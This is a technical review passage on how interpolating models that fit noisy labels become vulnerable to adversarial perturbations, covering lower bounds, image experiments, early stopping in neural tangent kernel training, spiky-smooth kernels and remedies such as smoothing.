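In Peng and Yang's regression bound, the extra adversarial risk from interpolation grows logarithmically with the number of training points within the attacker's reach. In classification, every flipped label is an error of the same size, so once the attacker can reach one flipped point, reaching a second does no further harm. The logarithmic growth therefore disappears, and the risk cannot exceed 1.

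More data still makes an interpolating classifier less robust until it reaches that limit. In the example, at r = 0.01, the share of vulnerable inputs rises from 1.6% with 1,000 training points to 15% with 10,000 and 79% with 100,000.

Classifiers can also fit noise without steep slopes. Many classifiers compute a score g(x) and predict class 1 when g(x) is positive. To fit a flipped label, the score only needs the opposite sign at that point. Dividing g by 1,000 makes every slope 1,000 times gentler without changing any prediction or the adversarial risk. The Lipschitz constant of the score is therefore informative only if we also fix how far from zero the score must be at the training points.

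The threshold also shrinks the area that a flipped label affects. When a classifier interpolates linearly across a triangle, or its higher-dimensional analogue, with labels of 0 and 1 at the corners and a threshold of 1/2, one wrong corner label makes the prediction wrong only where that corner has more than half of the weight. Belkin and colleagues give this share as 1/2^d, which is a quarter of a triangle and about a thousandth of the ten-dimensional shape. They prove that if the label noise stays clearly below one half everywhere, the classifier's limiting error is at most 1 + c₁·e^(−c₂d) times the best possible error, for positive constants c₁ and c₂. In regression, their bound for the same method falls only like 1/(d + 2).

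### Errors close to every input

Belkin and colleagues also studied where a consistent interpolating classifier makes errors, assuming that the inputs have a positive density on a bounded region and that labels can be wrong anywhere in it. Because the classifier is consistent, the probability that it disagrees with the best possible classifier goes to zero as the training set grows. Yet each wrongly labelled training point lies in a small "basin" of wrong predictions.

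Belkin and colleagues prove that these basins come arbitrarily close to every input. For any fixed distance, however small, the probability that every input in the region lies within that distance of a wrong prediction approaches one as n grows. To prove this, they cover the region with finitely many small balls, each of which eventually contains a wrongly labelled training point as n grows.

They suggest this may explain adversarial examples in neural networks, where random changes to an input rarely cause an error but a targeted search easily finds a change that does. However, the theorem gives no sample size, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular data set is large enough for the effect to matter.

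### Lower bounds with a sample size

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned the ball calculation into a theorem with an explicit sample size. They assume that K balls of radius r/2 together hold probability at least c₁, that each ball holds at least c₂/K, and that each contains a single class. If

n ≥ (K/(η·c₂))·ln(K/q),

then, with probability at least 1 − q, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least c₁ at radius r. Above this sample size, every ball is likely to contain a flipped point, and any two points in the same ball are at most r apart.

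Paleka and Sanyal doubted that real data sets contain such balls, and they removed both assumptions about them. Their theorem applies to any bounded, closed region C with positive probability μ(C). Let N be the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover C. If

n ≥ (8N/(μ(C)·η))·ln(2N/q),

then, with probability at least 1 − q, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4. The proof has four steps:

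1. One of the two classes holds at least half of the probability of C. Consider only the inputs of that class.
2. Cover these inputs with N balls and drop every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of their probability. The remaining balls still hold at least half of it.
3. By the ball calculation, each remaining ball is likely to contain a flipped training point of the chosen class.
4. The adversary can move any input of that class in a remaining ball to the flipped point. These inputs hold at least a quarter of the probability of C.

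The balls may contain both classes, because the proof counts only flipped points of the chosen class.

The theorem's constants are loose. On the unit square, if the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, then N is 100. With η = 5% and q = 1%, the theorem requires about 158,000 points to guarantee a risk of at least 25%. For uniform inputs, the direct calculation gives a risk of 86% with only 1,000 points, but the theorem covers any distribution of inputs.

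### Experiments with images

Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect on a simple problem made from two images, a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1. Each example was one of these images with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. They flipped some of the 4,000 training labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers. They then attacked the network with projected gradient descent, which searches in small steps for a harmful change to the input.

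When the pixel noise was weak, the network could not distinguish the mislabelled images from the others and failed to fit the flipped labels, and its ordinary and adversarial errors both stayed low. With pixel noise of variance 1, it fitted every label. For a range of flip rates, its test error then stayed close to zero while its adversarial error rose sharply. In a two-dimensional projection of the network's last layer, most of the adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training points, as the theory predicts.

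They found the same pattern on the full MNIST collection of handwritten digits, where adversarial error rose much faster with label noise than ordinary error did. They also gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000 images. Ordinary training fitted all of these labels. Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed inputs, left 997 training images misclassified, 994 of which had random labels. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted most of the wrong labels.

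Sanyal and colleagues also show that classifiers can be vulnerable without label noise. They construct such data on which every linear classifier that separates the classes has positive adversarial risk, while a classifier with a different representation has none.

### Too few data in high dimension

The main objection to these theorems is that they need far more data than anyone has, because the number of balls needed to cover a cube grows exponentially with the dimension. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and r = 0.2 per pixel, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their theorem requires at least 10^784 images. An exact cover takes 5^784 balls, or about 10^548, which is still far too many. Yet experiments show a strong effect with 50,000 images.

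No proof can close this gap for all classifiers and distributions, because a classifier on a high-dimensional sphere can fit exponentially many noisy labels and remain robust. Paleka and Sanyal therefore look for an explanation in the data or in the model.

Structure in the data can greatly reduce the required sample size. Suppose 10% of the inputs lie in a small cube whose side equals r, and the rest are spread over the unit cube. If the adversary can change every coordinate by up to r, one ball covers the small cube in any dimension. About 8,500 training points then guarantee an adversarial risk of 2.5% when η = 5% and q = 1%.

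Data near a surface of low dimension k would also help, because the number of balls would depend on k instead of d. Paleka and Sanyal checked whether this could explain results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Raising the flip rate η from 10% to 70% reduced the radius r needed for 80% adversarial error from 0.004 to 0.001. If the error depended on η·r^k, 4^k would equal 7, making k about 1.4. They consider a dimension below 2 unrealistic for photographs, so low dimension alone cannot account for the result.

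The remaining factor is the bias of the model, meaning the kinds of functions that a network and its training procedure tend to produce. Fitting a flipped label requires an error at only one point, but a network may make errors over a much wider region. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with inputs on a line in the plane and classifiers whose wrong regions are T-shaped. Each T's stem touches the line only at a mislabelled point, and its wide bar lies just above the line. The ordinary error stays low, but the adversary can push any input below the bar up into it. On the order of 1/η training points are then enough for a constant adversarial risk, whereas a classifier that is wrong only at the flipped points has an adversarial risk of order r.

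The success of the gradient attacks indirectly supports this explanation. The attacks would be unlikely to find isolated wrong points in hundreds of dimensions, so the regions of error seem to be wide. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer of k neurons, a sample size of poly(k, d)/η guarantees a constant adversarial risk for some distribution of inputs.

Other theorems show that training can favour non-robust networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) shows that gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks is biased towards such solutions even when robust ones exist. The result concerns perturbations of the training inputs and holds only when the number of training points is limited relative to d. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) shows that ReLU networks are also non-robust when the data contain many subclasses,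 and that a polynomial version of the activation function removes the problem. Both results support the idea of a harmful bias, but neither shows that flipped labels trigger it.

Overfitting does not always harm robustness in high dimension. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a theorem by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which adversarially trained linear classifiers overfit and still achieve near-optimal ordinary and adversarial risk if the perturbations are moderate. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which apply only when the adversary can reach flipped training points from many inputs.

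### Random, chosen and human label errors

Someone who wants to damage a classifier could choose which labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal compare random flips with a "poisoner" who inserts ηn wrongly labelled points wherever they put the most inputs within reach. Let R be the share of inputs within r of one of these points. Random flips at the same rate η reach at least R/2 of the inputs at radius 2r, with probability 1 − q, if the number of training points is at least

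(2n/R)·ln(ηn/q).

The difference between random noise and poisoning can be large in practice, although Paleka and Sanyal conclude that random noise is "almost as harmful as poisoning". For n = 10,000, η = 5%, R = 0.8 and q = 1%, the poisoner needs 500 wrong labels, while the theorem requires about 270,000 training points with 13,500 random flips. The doubled radius also matters more as the dimension grows, and in ten dimensions it multiplies the volume of a ball by 1,024.

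Human labelling mistakes seem to harm robustness less than random flips do. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three people had labelled each image and the majority decided the label. About 9% of the labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. On both data sets, networks that fitted the human labels were more robust than networks that fitted random errors at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

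They explain this by where the mistakes occur. People more often mislabel unusual images, which have few similar images near them, so an adversary can reach the wrong label from few test inputs. Paleka and Sanyal construct a distribution with half its probability on A intervals and the other half spread thinly over B intervals, where B is much larger than A. With a sample size of order A, up to logarithms, random flips everywhere force a constant adversarial risk. If the same number of flips falls only on the sparse half, some interpolating classifier has a risk of order A/B. This protection depends on the sample size, because with far more than B points the flips would fill the sparse half as well.

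A training method that ignored every isolated label would avoid fitting the noise, but it would also lose accuracy on unperturbed inputs, because some isolated examples are unusual images that are useful to learn. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that memorising such examples improves this accuracy but has little effect on robustness.

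## Robustness during training, and ways to keep it

A network trained by gradient descent learns the broad shape of the data first and fits the noisy labels later, so how much robustness it loses depends on when training ends. For regression with wide ReLU networks, Hou and colleagues found that a network stopped at the right time is as robust as any estimator can be, up to a constant factor, but that its adversarial risk grows with the sample size if training runs to the end.

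### Why a bounded norm protects an estimator

Hou and colleagues proved the adversarial rate r^(2·min(1, s*)) + n^(−2s*/(2s*+d)) for functions f* whose Sobolev norm of order s* is at most a fixed constant.

When s* is greater than d/2, the proof that an estimator can reach this rate uses the estimator's norm to bound its sensitivity to attack. Averaged over x, the largest squared change in f̂ that an adversary can cause by moving x within distance r is at most a constant times r^(2·min(1, s*)) times the squared norm of f̂. The adversarial risk is at most twice this averaged change plus twice the average risk. An estimator therefore reaches the optimal rate if its average risk is optimal and its norm stays bounded as n grows. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty has an optimal average risk. To guarantee the bounded norm, Hou and colleagues replace the ridge fit with the closest function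 whose norm is within the assumed limit.

When s* is at most d/2, f* can be unbounded. Hou and colleagues give an example that behaves like log(−log‖x − x₀‖) near a point x₀ and so goes to infinity there. This f* itself has infinite adversarial risk, because an adversary can push every input near x₀ towards the peak. A robust estimator has to be flatter than f*, so they remove all frequencies above 1/r from the fit. This requires knowing r, and they prove that for such a function no continuous estimator can reach the rate at every radius at once. Peng and Yang's estimator does not need r because it is for Hölder functions, which are bounded.

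A further version handles an unknown s* by comparing fits over a grid of penalties. Its guarantee is worse by a factor of log⁵ n, about 66,000 at n = 10,000, so the guarantee is of little use for data sets of ordinary size.

### Stopping as a ridge penalty

The networks in the main theorem have at least two hidden layers, and their output starts at exactly zero. In the NTK regime, the kernel's function space on the unit cube is the Sobolev space of order (d+1)/2. Hou and colleagues prove that for s* > d/2, gradient flow reaches the optimal adversarial rate if it stops at time

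t* = n^((d+1)/(2s*+d)).

With d = 2, s* = 1.5 and n = 10,000, t* is n^(3/5), or about 250. t* does not depend on r, so the same stopping time works for every radius.

Stopping has this effect because gradient flow fits the components of the labels at different speeds. Let μ be an eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by n. By time t, the flow has fitted a share 1 − e^(−tμ) of the labels' component in that direction. Ridge regression with a penalty of λ per data point fits a share μ/(μ + λ). If λ = 1/t, the two shares are close:

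| tμ | Share fitted at time t | Share fitted with ridge penalty 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% |

Gradient flow's share is always larger, but by at most a factor of 1.3. Both methods keep components with eigenvalues well above 1/t and suppress those well below it. Smooth patterns have large eigenvalues and rapid oscillations have small ones, so the signal is mostly in the components that the flow fits early. The noise is spread evenly over all n components.

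In the example, the eigenvalues fall like i^(−3/2), so, ignoring constants, about 250^(2/3) ≈ 40 of the 10,000 components have eigenvalues above 1/t*. The stopped network has fitted these 40 components, which contain only about 0.4% of the noise.

The stopping time also keeps the norm bounded. For ridge regression with penalty 1/t, the squared norm of order s* is at most of order

1 + t^((2s*+d)/(d+1))/n,

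and the second term reaches 1 exactly at t*. If training lasts ten times longer, that term becomes 46 times larger in the example, while the noise error in the average risk grows less than fivefold. The limit on what an adversary can gain therefore deteriorates much faster than the average risk. This fits the car experiment of Peng and Yang, in which the adversarial error reached its minimum slightly before the ordinary error did.

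The theorem is safest for s* up to (d+1)/2. Its proof uses convergence rates for functions in spaces built from the kernel, and these spaces coincide with Sobolev spaces as long as f* is no smoother than the kernel. For a much smoother f*, they can also impose conditions at the edge of the cube that a function in a Sobolev space need not meet. Haas and colleagues ran into the same obstacle and proved their Theorem 6 on a sphere, which has no edge.

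The network must also be wide. The gap between it and its kernel description is at most of order m^(−1/12)·√(ln m), where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Ignoring constants, this bound is 1.3 at 100,000 units and falls to 0.1 only at around 10²² units. Real networks may follow the kernel much more closely than the bound requires, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a close match at any width anyone could build.

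### Training past the stopping time

As training time goes to infinity, the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolant of the NTK. The lower bound of Hou and colleagues described earlier then implies that its adversarial risk is at least of order log(n·r^d) if n·r^d goes to infinity.

Their Theorem 5.3 extends this bound to finite training times, namely to every t above n^(1+6/d). The proof has three steps:

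1. The smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix equals the distance q between the two closest inputs, up to constant factors. The two closest points alone show why it cannot be larger. For a Laplace kernel of width 1, which has the same function space, their 2 × 2 matrix has the eigenvalue 1 − e^(−q), or about q. The corresponding component is the difference between the two labels.
2. At time t, the flow has therefore left unfitted at most a share of about e^(−tq/n) of any component.
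3. Since q is usually about n^(−2/d), this share is negligible at t = n^(1+6/d). The network's output is then so close to the interpolant's that the lower bound carries over.

Step 3 as printed omits a factor of the inverse kernel matrix, which can be as large as a constant times 1/q. The conclusion still holds because, with probability close to one, q is at least n^(−3/d), and the remaining gap is then exponentially small even with the factor included.

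Hou and colleagues say that they characterise precisely when the damage occurs during training. In fact their time is sufficient but much later than necessary. The flow needs a time of about n/q to fit the closest pair, which is n^(1+2/d), and it fits typical noisy labels sooner still. For d = 2, s* = 1.5 and n = 10,000, leaving out constants:

| Time | Value | State of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| n^((d+1)/(2s*+d)) | 250 | Optimal adversarial rate |
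| n^(1+1/d) | 1 million | The flow has fitted most noisy labels |
| n^(1+2/d) | 100 million | The flow has fitted even the closest pair |
| n^(1+6/d) | 10¹⁶ | Theorem 5.3 applies |

The second time is also the threshold in Theorem 6 of Haas and colleagues, after which the average risk of such kernels stays above a constant. An ordinary wide ReLU network therefore loses its accuracy on unperturbed inputs long before Theorem 5.3 starts to apply.

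### The adversarial risk of the spiky-smooth kernel

The spiky-smooth kernel is a harder test, because its average risk stays low when training runs to the end. Hou and colleagues add a Laplace spike to the NTK, with height ρ = n^(−1/5) and width γ = n^(−3/d). For n = 10,000 and d = 2, ρ is 0.16 and γ is one millionth. They rely on a result from Haas and colleagues that the interpolant is consistent for smooth f* that vanish near the edge of the cube. In Theorem 5.5, they show that the adversarial risk is at least of order log(n·r^d) for every t above n^(1+6/d).

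The theorem proves less than the "infinite adversarial risk after a finite training time" described in the paper's introduction. For any given n and t, the risk is finite, because after time t the weights on the kernel functions have a norm of at most t/n times the norm of the labels. The lower bound goes to infinity only as n grows, and the training time it requires also grows with n. The bound grows slowly. With d = 2 and r = 0.05, log(n·r^d) is 3.2 for 10,000 points, 7.8 for a million and 14.7 for a billion. A lower bound by Peng and Yang shows that other interpolators do no better in order of growth, so the divergence is not specific to this kernel.

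The time in the theorem is far too late, as it was for the plain NTK. The proof uses only that adding the spike cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, so it gives the same time as for the plain NTK. But the spike raises that eigenvalue a lot. The following calculation is not in the paper. Since the spike keeps every eigenvalue above roughly ρ, the flow has left at most a fraction e^(−tρ/n) of any component unfitted at time t.

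At t = n/ρ = n^(6/5), or 63,000 for n = 10,000, this share is at most 37%. At n^(6/5)·ln n, or about 580,000, it is at most 1/n, and every prediction at a training point differs from its label by at most 1% of the labels' root mean square. The argument about the highest and lowest labels then applies almost unchanged. The adversarial risk is therefore at least of order log(n·r^d) at times only slightly above n^(6/5), whereas the theorem requires a time of 10¹⁶ in two dimensions.

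The consistency claim needs a correction. Hou and colleagues set the spike's coefficient to n^(−1/5), but the consistency condition applies to the penalty per data point, which is that coefficient divided by n, or n^(−6/5). The formula for the noise error of ridge regression then gives about σ²·n^(−0.2) in two dimensions and σ²·n^(−0.04) in four, or 0.16σ² and 0.69σ² at n = 10,000. In five or more dimensions, the error does not go to zero as n grows. If the threshold that Haas and colleagues proved on the sphere also holds on the cube, the kernel as written is therefore consistent only for d up to 4.

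With the coefficient n^(4/5), the kernel is consistent in every fixed dimension. The flow also fits the noise earlier, at times slightly above n^(1/5). The lower bound on adversarial risk holds for both coefficients because it depends only on whether the fit reaches the labels.

### Experiments on training time

Hou and colleagues computed the exact gradient flow of the NTK for three data sets, with sample sizes from 50 to 400 and radii of 0, 0.02 and 0.05:

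- inputs uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with f*(x) = sin(2πx) and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3;
- inputs uniform on the five-dimensional cube, with the same sine function applied to the average of the coordinates and the same noise;
- a medical data set that relates ten measurements, such as age, body mass index and blood pressure, to the progression of diabetes.

In all three data sets, the adversarial risk fell to a minimum and then rose. It rose drastically in the one-dimensional data set and levelled off well above the minimum in the other two.

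The one-dimensional result agrees with the theory on interpolation. With 400 points and r = 0.05, an adversary can reach about 40 noisy labels from a typical input. The largest squared noise among them averages about six times the noise variance, so every interpolator has an adversarial risk of roughly 0.5, compared with about 0.06 for the true function.

The five-dimensional result has a different cause. With 400 training points, the expected number within 0.05 of an input is less than 0.001, so the adversary almost never reaches one. The curves are U-shaped even at r = 0, so the rise comes from the ordinary harm that smooth kernels do when they fit noise. The rise is not evidence for or against the logarithmic bound.

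The paper also reports results for an actual network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, trained by gradient descent on ten points in one dimension. Its adversarial loss was again U-shaped. At the best stopping time the fitted curve was smooth and close to f*, but by the end of training it had a peak at each noisy label. These peaks are much wider than the spikes of a spiky-smooth kernel, because the NTK interpolant in one dimension is almost a straight line between neighboring labels. Ten points are too few to test any rate, so the experiment only illustrates the mechanism.

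### Averaging predictions over random inputs

Hou and colleagues then tried to repair the interpolants without changing the training, using randomised smoothing. To predict at x, they computed predictions at many copies of x perturbed with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, discarded the most extreme predictions and averaged the rest. The trimming rate was 0.35 or 0.49, and at 0.49 the result is close to the median.

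The smoothed estimator's adversarial risk stayed stable in one dimension, even after a million training steps. The estimator did poorly on the five-dimensional data and the diabetes data, and Hou and colleagues conclude that the method needs further study.

The spacing of the data probably explains the difference. With 400 points on the interval, about 80 lie within 0.1 of a typical input, so smoothing averages over many independent noise terms. In five dimensions, the random perturbation moves an input by about 0.22, and only about one training point lies that close, so the smoothed prediction still depends mostly on one or two noisy labels. A larger perturbation would average over more labels, but it would also blur f*. Even in one dimension, plain averaging over perturbations with standard deviation 0.1 reduces the sine curve's amplitude by 18%, although trimming lessens this effect.

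Smoothing should work better on a spiky-smooth fit, which the experiment did not include. In the earlier example with a thousand points on a line, spikes of half-width 10⁻⁶ cover 0.2% of the inputs. Randomly perturbed copies of x would rarely land on a spike, and trimming would discard the few that did, leaving a local average of the smooth part.

### Stopping early, leaving a residual or dropping the spikes

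Early stopping has the strongest theoretical support because it reaches the optimal rate. However, t* depends on the smoothness of f*, which users don't know, so they have to choose the stopping time with held-out data. Training error can serve as a rough warning, since it is still about σ² at t*, and by Theorem 1 of Haas and colleagues, an ordinary kernel fit is already inconsistent when its training error is clearly below σ².

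Early stopping also leaves a residual at each label. These residuals are close to the noise, so a network stopped early fits the labels to within a tolerance of order √(log n) without any special design. Peng and Yang found that allowing this tolerance does not worsen the order of the rate. Setting such a tolerance directly gives the same rate but is no more accurate than the underlying fit.

Early stopping is less suitable for a spiky-smooth kernel. With a penalty of λ per point, the flow fits the spikes at a time of about 1/λ. At the same time, it fits the weakest useful components of the signal, whose eigenvalues are about λ. If ρ is well chosen, stopping before the spikes have grown therefore also loses part of the signal.

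Training to the end and then dropping the spikes is better, since this leaves the ridge fit and the removal requires no computation. In the example with a thousand points, it lowers the adversarial risk at r = 10⁻³ from 1.47 back to about 0.01. The norm argument applies to the ridge fit, so with a suitable penalty its adversarial risk has the optimal order.

Haas and colleagues trained a network with a sine added to the ReLU. The sine part can also be removed, because the ReLU part alone stays close to f*, but they did not test the network against adversarial changes. An ordinary ReLU network does not allow this removal, because it has no separate part that contains the noise.

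All these remedies give up exact interpolation. This doesn't worsen the convergence rate of the average risk, since ridge regression achieves the same rates as the interpolating kernel.

Exact fitting can help when the labels are accurate. If they come from a deterministic computer simulation, σ is zero and the interpolation term in the adversarial risk vanishes, so a fit that misses them only adds error. With a little noise, the increase in adversarial risk from interpolation is still small. Exact fitting can also preserve a correct label that looks like noise because no similar examples lie nearby, as with unusual images in classification. Early stopping and ridge penalties smooth such a label away, and dropping the spikes removes it along with the errors. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that f* is smooth and the data dense, so they don't show how much accuracy would be lost.
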